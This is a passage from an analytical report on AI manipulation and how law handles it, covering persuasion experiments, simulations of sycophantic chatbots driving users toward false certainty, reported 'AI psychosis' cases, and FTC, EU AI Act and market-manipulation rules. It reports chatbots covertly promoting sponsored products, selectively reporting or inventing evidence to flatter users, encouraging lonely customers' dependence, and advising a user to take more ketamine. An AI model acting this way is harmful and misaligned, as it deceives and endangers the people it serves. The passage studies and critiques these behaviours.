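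Hidden influence can be much stronger when people use a system to make the decision it is designed to influence. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose a book using either an ordinary search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored without telling participants. Persuasion by the chatbot nearly tripled the rate at which people chose sponsored books. So the small effect of covert political argument is no reason to think a shopping assistant that covertly promotes products would be harmless.

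### What averages leave out

All these results are averages or proportions, and an average can hide a vulnerable minority. A mean shift of 0.034 standard deviations could mean that everyone moved very slightly, or that 3.4 per cent of people moved by a full standard deviation and nobody else moved. The difference matters a great deal to a developer who wants to protect vulnerable users.

Large studies can miss vulnerable users, just as a random sample of test users can. Akbulut and colleagues' nine studies each had three groups of about 374 people. If one person in a thousand were extremely susceptible, most groups would contain no such person. Pooling the groups would help only a little, because it would yield about ten such people, who would have faced different topics and treatments.

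Researchers also have ethical reasons not to measure serious harm directly. Akbulut and colleagues kept the stakes low because they could not justify causing real harm, and they left mental health, companionship and romance to later work. Google DeepMind adds that behaviour in such a controlled setting does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world. An effect-based guarantee would need the most evidence about vulnerable users, and experiments on them are the hardest to justify ethically.

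### False beliefs in ideal reasoners

The people at risk may not be unusually credulous. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who applies Bayes's rule perfectly and a sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to agree with whatever the user says.

The user wants to know whether a claim, such as "vaccines are safe," is true. In the simulations the claim is true, and the user initially gives it a probability of 0.5. Each round has four steps.

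1. The user states an opinion, choosing each side with a probability equal to her current belief in it.
2. The chatbot privately receives two pieces of evidence. Each independently supports the truth with probability 0.6 and the falsehood with probability 0.4.
3. The chatbot reports one piece of evidence. An impartial chatbot picks one at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever will most increase the user's belief in the opinion she has just stated, and may invent it.
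4. The user updates her belief.

The chatbot is sycophantic in any round with probability π. It does not need to know whether the claim is true, and has no long-run goal of convincing the user of either side.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π and counted how often the user became at least 99 per cent confident in the falsehood. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It happened significantly more often even when π was only 0.1, and in half of all conversations when π was 1. In that case the user learns nothing about the world and ends up convinced of whichever side she happened to voice first.

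Preventing the chatbot from inventing evidence reduced the problem but did not remove it. A chatbot that is always sycophantic but reports only real evidence can still report evidence for the user's opinion unless both pieces point the other way.

| User's stated opinion | Impartial chatbot supports it | Truthful sycophant supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 60% of the time | 84% of the time |
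| The falsehood | 40% of the time | 64% of the time |

Every report is accurate and multiplies the user's odds on the side it supports by 1.5, and she makes no mistake in her arithmetic. If she believes the falsehood with probability p, she will hear evidence for it with probability 0.64p + 0.16(1 − p). This is more than one half once p exceeds about 0.71, and from then on the conversation tends to push her further towards the falsehood. Starting from 0.5, she passes that point after hearing three more reports for the falsehood than for the truth.

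She wrongly assumes that the chatbot picks its facts impartially. So Chandra and colleagues also simulated an informed user, who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates π as the conversation proceeds. This user went wrong much less often, but still significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. Above 0.5, sycophancy became easy to detect and the user went wrong less often. A chatbot that reported only real evidence misled informed users more effectively than one that invented it, probably because selective truth is harder to recognize.

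When the truth holds, an informed user reaches 99 per cent confidence in the falsehood at most about 1 per cent of the time, averaged over the degrees of sycophancy she considered possible. This is because a series of reports that is 99 times likelier if the falsehood holds than if the truth does can occur in at most one conversation in 99 when the truth holds. Most of the danger in the model comes from trusting the chatbot's choice of facts, which is a mild and common form of credulity. One per cent is still a lot for a service with hundreds of millions of users, though few of them will reason this well.

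An effect-based guarantee that covered only people who reason perfectly would still be meaningful. With an impartial chatbot, even the trusting user reaches 99 per cent confidence in the falsehood in under 0.8 per cent of conversations. A limit of 1 per cent on such conversations would therefore allow an impartial chatbot to speak freely and rule out one that always flatters. But the guarantee would not protect people who reason imperfectly.

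### What the flattering chatbot intends

Intent-based definitions differ on whether this chatbot manipulates the user. In each round it chooses its reply in order to raise the user's belief in what she has just said, so by Definition 13 it intends to raise that belief. A rule against trying to change people's beliefs in any way would forbid this, but it would also forbid teaching.

A rule against trying to cause beliefs that the system thinks are false would allow the truthful version, since the system may not know whether the user is right. The test for exploiting weak reasoning would also allow it if the user reasons correctly from what she knows. Under Klenk's indifference view, it would be manipulative, because the system selects facts that are agreeable to the user rather than to show her what reasons she has.

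Under each of these definitions, the chatbot does not intend to make the user certain of a falsehood. The user becomes certain over many rounds in which the chatbot chooses each reply without planning beyond it. The user's belief is delicate but not stable, so removing any long-term incentive to influence it would not prevent this.

### Reported cases

Chandra and colleagues built their model to explain what journalists have called "AI psychosis", in which people become dangerously confident of outlandish beliefs after long conversations with a chatbot. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. He took more ketamine on the chatbot's advice, and he cut ties with his family. Another user, Allan Brooks, became convinced he had made a fundamental mathematical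 discovery. Transcripts show that both men came to suspect the chatbot of flattering them, but their delusions kept getting worse.

Chandra and colleagues cite press reports from 2025 that give some idea of the scale. The Human Line Project, which collects such cases, had documented almost 300. Reporters had linked serious cases to at least 14 deaths, and families had filed five wrongful death lawsuits against AI companies.

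These figures do not establish that chatbots caused the harm. A lawsuit contains allegations, and a collection of cases has no comparison group of similar people who did not use a chatbot. A transcript can show that a chatbot encouraged a delusion, but not whether the person would have developed one without it. The simulations show that flattery alone can produce false certainty, but not that it did so in any particular case. They also do not address other features of these cases, such as withdrawal from friends or excessive time with the chatbot.

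The flattery itself is easier to trace, because it comes from training on users' approval. Nobody has to intend it, as in the experiments where models learned to target a vulnerable minority. Chandra and colleagues cite a measurement by Fanous and colleagues that puts π at 50 to 70 per cent across several leading models in 2025, but only as a rough guide.

Some users notice the flattery and don't mind it. In one study that Chandra and colleagues review, a participant described the chatbot as manipulating people, but "just not in a bad way". The warnings that protected participants in Smith and colleagues' experiment identified a harmful hidden objective. These warnings might work less well on someone who knows that a chatbot flatters and likes it for that reason.

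### Harm without intent as negligence

These cases suggest an objection to intent-based definitions. Even if a developer proved that its chatbot never intends to deceive or harm anyone, someone like Torres could still come to believe that he was living in a false universe.

A defender of intent-based definitions can reply that this harm is real but is not manipulation. We call a careless driver who kills someone negligent, and we don't conclude that the definition of murder is too narrow. Similarly, a company that releases a chatbot that endangers some of its users may have been negligent or sold a defective product. Classifying the harm correctly also helps identify the right remedy. A seller that exploits its customers has to change its aim, but a chatbot that habitually flatters users needs different training, and perhaps a way of detecting when a conversation has gone wrong.

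This reply seems right about what "manipulation" means, but it is less reassuring about a guarantee that a chatbot cannot manipulate users. Users who hear that a company has proved this will probably think the chatbot is safe to trust, and trust is what made the simulated users vulnerable. The reply also applies less easily to a developer that knows what its training does. If a company has seen that rewarding approval produces flattery, and that flattery harms some users, then continuing to reward approval is closer to recklessness than to a simple accident, even if the company doesn't intend the harm.

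A duty of care would also need a listener model, though not one that covers every conceivable listener. Under one traditional test of negligence, which the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, people are negligent if they omit a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose that a chatbot has 10 million users, that its flattery causes severe delusions in one user in 100,000, and that training it to flatter less would halve that rate but lose $20 million in business. The training would prevent 50 cases, so Hand's test requires it if the harm in each case amounts to more than $400,000. If the true rate were one in a million, the training would prevent only five cases, and the harm in each would have to exceed $4 million.

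To apply the test, a developer has to estimate how many people react badly and how much they suffer. A listener who would lose his mind on hearing "good morning" hardly affects the calculation, because there are so few like him. The duty is therefore not vacuous, but it doesn't guarantee any particular person's safety, since a developer can take every worthwhile precaution and still harm someone.

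Checking that a developer has taken a precaution can be easier than showing that the precaution is worthwhile. A tester can measure flattery without a listener model by asking a chatbot the same factual question several times, changing only the user's stated opinion, and checking whether the answer changes. But deciding how much flattery to allow requires a listener model. In Chandra and colleagues' simulations, less flattery was always safer for the trusting user. For the informed user of a chatbot that invents evidence, reducing flattery from π = 0.9 to π = 0.5 could make things worse, because the remaining flattery would be harder to notice.

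A duty of care can also depend on what a particular user has revealed. Jiang and colleagues analysed the sentences in which sales assistants used a customer's situation to promote the operator's goal. When customers said they had nobody to talk to, 44 to 46 per cent of these sentences encouraged dependence by offering the assistant as someone they could rely on. The researchers did not measure whether any customer became dependent on an assistant, but a developer could see the risk without that evidence.

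The results also suggest that developers can do better. GPT-5.4-mini promoted the operator's goal in 31.3 per cent of replies when the instructions stated it openly. But the increase in exploitation due to the goal was 6.7 percentage points smaller among customers who were short of money than among those who had plenty. In one reply, the model advised a customer with little money not to pay for the seat selection that the airline had instructed it to sell. If one company's model can respond to a disclosed weakness with more care, it is harder for other companies to argue that such care is impractical. But a precaution that depends on disclosure might not have protected Torres in time, because he had no history of mental illness and at first only wanted help with his office work.

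## Intent and the credulous listener in law

Hand's test for negligence comes from accident law. Legislators and courts have also dealt with misleading speech, mainly in advertising and financial markets, and have tried both ways around the problem of the most credulous listener. Consumer law mostly specifies which listener counts and does not require intent, while US law on market manipulation mostly requires it.

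### From the credulous to the reasonable consumer

US courts in the 1930s and 1940s came close to protecting everyone. In 1937 the Supreme Court upheld an order against sellers who offered people a "free" encyclopedia and then charged them for its updates. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the law protects the trusting as well as the suspicious. In 1944 a federal appeals court upheld an order against the name of a face cream, Rejuvenescence, although it accepted that worldly customers would not expect the cream to make them young again. The textbook chapter *Chapter 24 Unfair Trade Practices and the Federal Trade Commission* quotes an appeals court's view that the law protects a public that includes "the ignorant, the unthinking, and the credulous". Before 1983, the chapter adds, a claim was unlawful if it had the "capacity to deceive", even if it deceived no one. Taken literally, that standard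 protects even the most credulous listener, and so forbids every claim.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces this law, was already retreating from the literal reading in 1963, when it considered a swimming aid whose seller called it invisible. It observed that a few misguided people may believe all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but an American baker who sells Danish pastry does not deceive anyone. The FTC (1983) made this the general rule in its policy statement on deception, under which it finds deception when a claim, omission or practice is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances, on a point likely to affect what the consumer does. Two commissioners dissented, and critics feared that deception would become harder to prove. The FTC adopted the test in a 1984 decision, according to a brief by the US Department of Justice.

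The FTC avoids the problem of the most credulous listener by asking how reasonable consumers would understand a claim. It doesn't have to prove intent, so a seller who sincerely believes a misleading claim still breaks the rule. A practice is deceptive if it misleads "a significant minority of reasonable consumers", so the test covers more than the average consumer. If reasonable people can take a claim in two ways, the seller is liable when either meaning is false. This is close to a worst-case guarantee for reasonable consumers, and someone has to justify who counts as reasonable. The FTC can use surveys, expert opinion and consumers' testimony about how they understood a claim.

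When a seller targets a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would respond. It notes that dying people may be particularly susceptible to exaggerated claims of a cure. An advertisement to doctors can assume more knowledge. Suppose 2,000 of a shop's 100,000 customers would misread an offer. If the shop sends it to everyone, it misleads 2 per cent of its audience, which may be too few to matter. If it uses purchase records to choose 2,500 recipients who include all 2,000, it misleads 80 per cent. The offer and the number of people misled are the same, but the ordinary member of the audience now misreads it. A seller whose system learns to recognize and target credulous buyers could therefore lose the protection of the general standard.

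Intent still matters in one respect, because the FTC presumes that an interpretation is reasonable if the seller intended to convey it. A baker who set out to convince customers that his pastry came from Denmark could not defend himself by calling them foolish. The presumption therefore protects unusually credulous people only from sellers who mislead them on purpose.

The FTC also considers sellers' incentives. It is more cautious about bringing cases over cheap products that people buy often and can easily judge for themselves, because a seller who depends on repeat purchases has little reason to deceive.

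### The average consumer in EU law

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 also specifies a listener, the average consumer. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, describe this consumer as reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. Authorities only have to show that a practice was likely to affect the average consumer's decision, not that it misled a certain percentage of people. In a 2024 case about the Italian firm Compass Banca, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases may impair an average consumer's decisions.

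The directive has a separate test for clearly identifiable groups that are especially vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity. If a trader could reasonably foresee that a practice would distort the behaviour of only such a group, authorities judge the practice by its effect on the group's average member. The test therefore protects credulous people as a group without judging a practice by its effect on the most credulous of them.

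Some practices are unlawful whoever the listener is. For example, a seller may not try to rush customers by falsely claiming that an offer will last only a very short time. The online shop's assistant did something close to this with its false warning. Authorities can enforce such a ban without a model of the listener, but legislators can only ban tricks they have already thought of.

### Article 5 of the AI Act

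The EU's AI Act covers both aims and effects. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that influence people below the level of their awareness, or that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", if the aim or the result is a material distortion of how a person or group behaves. The technique must also appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". This ban also applies whether materially distorting behaviour is the system's objective or its effect, and it too requires that significant harm be at least reasonably likely.

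According to the European Commission, a company's intent to distort behaviour is sufficient for the ban but not necessary. The Commission reads the word "purposefully" in the ban as covering techniques that "objectively aim" to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy, even if nobody means any harm. This includes manipulation that a system picked up from its training data or learned because human raters rewarded it. The therapy chatbot that learned to encourage drug use could therefore fall under the ban whether or not it had an aim.

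The Commission exempts behaviour that is "merely incidental", as long as the provider has taken appropriate measures against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. It may also excuse a chatbot that sometimes invents facts, particularly if the provider warned users, added safeguards and kept the chatbot out of sensitive areas such as health. These exceptions work more like a duty of care than a test of intent, because they depend on what the provider did about a foreseeable risk.

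Several of the conditions prevent the problem of the most credulous listener, which a ban on effects could otherwise have recreated. If a system's accurate warning about two medicines panics one patient, the system has not used a forbidden technique, so authorities don't have to consider the patient's response. When they do have to consider how people respond, they normally look at an average member of the targeted group, but they may look at a specific individual if the manipulation was highly personalized. This doesn't require them to protect every conceivable listener, because they are considering an actual person.

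The requirement of significant harm excludes many other cases. The Commission lists severity, cumulative effects, scale, the victim's vulnerability, duration and reversibility as factors in judging whether harm is significant. Bruises would usually not be enough, though minor harms to children need a closer look. Harm from outside causes that the company could not reasonably foresee does not count. The online shop's false warning would probably not break Article 5 if it only led people to buy a kettle a week early, although it could still break consumer law.

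Article 5(1)(b) protects vulnerable users more strongly, because authorities do not have to show that the system impaired their ability to make an informed decision. But it covers few kinds of vulnerability. Heavy debt or temporary unemployment may qualify, while loneliness does not, because anyone can be lonely. Customers in Jiang and colleagues' experiment disclosed four weaknesses, of which severe lack of money might count but having nobody to ask probably would not. The Commission accepts that exploiting other weaknesses may fall under Article 5(1)(a), but authorities would then have to identify a manipulative or deceptive technique.

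### Criticism, enforcement and amendment

The Commission's first draft of these bans, in 2021, applied only if someone used the system "in order to" distort behaviour. Cohen (2023), in *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that the draft left unclear whether that person also had to intend the resulting harm. The final text does not require intent to distort behaviour or to cause harm.

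Cohen's larger objection was that the draft dealt with hidden content, such as an image that flashes by too quickly to notice. A manipulative system can show people only visible content and still hide the fact that it chose that content to influence them. The later addition of "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" addresses much of this objection. Cohen also argued that the draft treated vulnerability as a property of certain groups and did not account for a system's ability to find weaknesses peculiar to one person. That criticism still applies to Article 5(1)(b). For example, no legislator would have listed users whose favourite colour was red as a vulnerable group, but the model learned to target them.

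By June 2023 the European Parliament had proposed a version of the ban that covered effects and also protected people's known or predicted personality traits. Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, wanted to extend this protection to other psychological traits, including suggestibility, which would have come close to making credulity a protected characteristic. They also wanted the ban to cover changes in preferences, because a system might change what someone wants long before that person does anything harmful as a result. The final text mentions neither personality nor suggestibility.

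Franklin and colleagues defined "purposefully manipulative" by combining incentive, intent and covertness, the criteria that Carroll and Chan's team had set out. For intent, they used a version of Ashton's conditions, including foresight. Their definition is more exact than the Commission's reading, but it would not cover a harmful chatbot that predicted nothing about its users.

No authority appears to have published a decision under either manipulation ban by early December 2026. The bans took effect on 2 February 2025. Paul, Weiss's *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* states that penalties apply from 2 August 2025 and that the guidelines are not binding. IBTimes UK's *Chatbots Must Now Confess They're AI and Deepfakes Need Labels* reports that the EU's AI Office and national authorities gained formal power to enforce the bans only on 2 August 2026. Euronews'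 *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the Act's first enforcement test concerned incidents at AI laboratories, not the manipulation of users.

The EU also amended Article 5 in July 2026, adding two bans that apply from 2 December (Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, 2026). They cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images or recordings of identifiable people without their consent (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). Neither ban depends on the system's aim or a viewer's response. An authority can look at the output and, for the second kind of material, at whether the person consented.

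### Market manipulation

Intent plays a much larger part in US rules on financial markets. Honest traders routinely push up prices by buying large blocks of shares, and they cancel orders that others may have acted on. Because an honest trade and a manipulative one can look identical, US law generally distinguishes them by the trader's purpose. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 bans trading that moves a price or creates an appearance of activity, if its purpose is to induce others to buy or sell. A 2010 law on commodity futures bans "spoofing", or placing an order with the intent to cancel it before it can be filled. Recklessness is enough, however, for some fraud-based kinds of manipulation.

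Under the UK's civil rules, a person manipulates the market by placing an order that gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price. The regulator does not have to prove intent, and in 2010 the Court of Appeal took the same view of earlier legislation in a case against the broker Winterflood. The argument for this approach is that a false price misleads other investors whatever the trader intended, and that civil penalties exist to keep prices reliable. The separate criminal offence of creating a misleading impression does require intent.

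The UK approach requires a listener, which legislation from 2000 defined as the "regular user", a reasonable person who regularly deals in the market concerned. The current rules also make purpose relevant as a defence, since traders can avoid liability for some misleading signals by showing that they had legitimate reasons and followed an accepted market practice.

In 2011, Michael Coscia used a program that placed large futures orders to move prices, cancelled them almost at once, and profited from small orders on the other side. The UK regulator fined him about $900,000 in 2013, and a US jury convicted him in 2015. The US prosecutors had to prove what Coscia intended, and the programmer could testify about what he had asked for. If a learning algorithm had discovered the same strategy while maximizing profit, there would have been no such request. Prosecutors could still try to show that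 the firm knew what the algorithm was doing and kept running it, but a firm that did not know would have a strong defence against a spoofing charge.

The UK regulator could act against that firm without proving that anyone wanted the false signals. But an algorithm that cancels orders only because the market has changed may produce a similar pattern, so its owner has to predict how other traders, many of them also algorithms, will interpret it. The regulator, like the FTC, has to decide whose misunderstandings count.

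### Functional legal intent

Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent* (2026), propose a way to apply intent-based rules when no human intended a system's particular act. They argue that legal intent has never simply described someone's state of mind. A court can hold a man to a contract he says he signed as a joke, if the other party reasonably took him seriously. Courts can also convict a company of a crime that requires intent, by attributing its employees' states of mind to the company. Gervais and Nay would treat an AI system's conduct as intentional wherever this serves the purposes of a particular area of law. The people who built or deployed the system would remain responsible, and the system would not become a legal person.

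Courts would weigh five factors:

- how far the system chose its own means without human control
- whether it kept pursuing its goal when it met obstacles
- whether its design encouraged people to rely on it
- how difficult its behaviour is to explain
- where the company deployed it, with a lower threshold for risky fields and vulnerable users

The same conduct might count as intentional in a claim for compensation but not in a criminal trial.

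To test for persistence, Gervais and Nay asked an AI agent 50 times to build a working web server while they introduced failures such as missing software and corrupted settings. The agent often changed its methods and sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. This is good evidence of persistence in a task assigned by the prompt, but it is little help in identifying manipulation. An assistant's persistence in pursuing sales doesn't show whether making customers feel hurried is one of its goals.

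The main alternative is to disregard the system's intent. Gervais and Nay cite Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who in 2024 described AI programs as risky agents that lack intentions. Ayres and Balkin point out that the law can either ascribe intent to such agents or hold them to a standard of behaviour, usually reasonableness, and they favour objective standards for AI. Gervais and Nay reply that if the law treats a system's behaviour as inert, each of the humans involved can blame its autonomy, leaving nobody responsible. But negligence rules can assign responsibility without a finding about what the system intended, and so can the rules on dangerous animals, which Gervais and Nay themselves discuss. The owner of a dog known to bite has to pay for the injuries it causes, whatever the dog intended. In the chatbot lawsuit against Character.AI, the court likewise let claims proceed on the basis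 of design and foreseeable harm.

A developer who wanted to use functional intent in a formal guarantee would face another problem, because three of its five factors do not concern the system's aims. Reliance and deployment depend partly on the system's users, so they require a listener model. The difficulty of explaining the system depends on what investigators know. If a verifier worked out how an opaque system chose its messages, the system would count as less intentional on that factor, even though it had not changed.

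### Single cases and advance guarantees

A court usually judges particular conduct after the event, with evidence about who heard a message and what they did. It can leave "reasonable" and "significant" without exact definitions until a case requires a decision. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* says that even the bans in Article 5 require case-by-case assessment. A verifier needs exact definitions before the system sends anything, so someone must turn "reasonable consumer" into a set R of listener models and "mislead" into a number such as the tolerance ε.

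With those choices made, a developer could adapt the FTC's approach. The first condition would limit effects on reasonable listeners by requiring

|b(m) − w(m)| ≤ ε for every listener b in R,

where, as before, b(m) is the listener's belief after message m and w(m) is the belief that the evidence warrants. The second condition would forbid the system to intend a larger error in anyone, including people outside R. If R is narrow enough, the first condition leaves room for useful messages, and the second depends on the system's own model of its listeners. A credulous person outside R would then have the same partial protection as the customer who thinks all Danish pastry is Danish.

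Choosing R would be harder for a chatbot than for an advertisement. An advertiser shows one claim to many people, so the FTC can ask a sample of them what they took it to mean. A chatbot writes new messages for each user, and nobody can survey the public about every one. Even a formal test that agreed with a well-informed court in 99.9 per cent of conversations would be wrong about 10,000 out of 10 million. Courts make mistakes too, but a higher court can overturn a decision, and judges can revise their idea of a reasonable consumer as they see new cases. If a developer leaves a common kind of person out of R, the proof remains valid, and the developer may not notice the omission until those people have been harmed.
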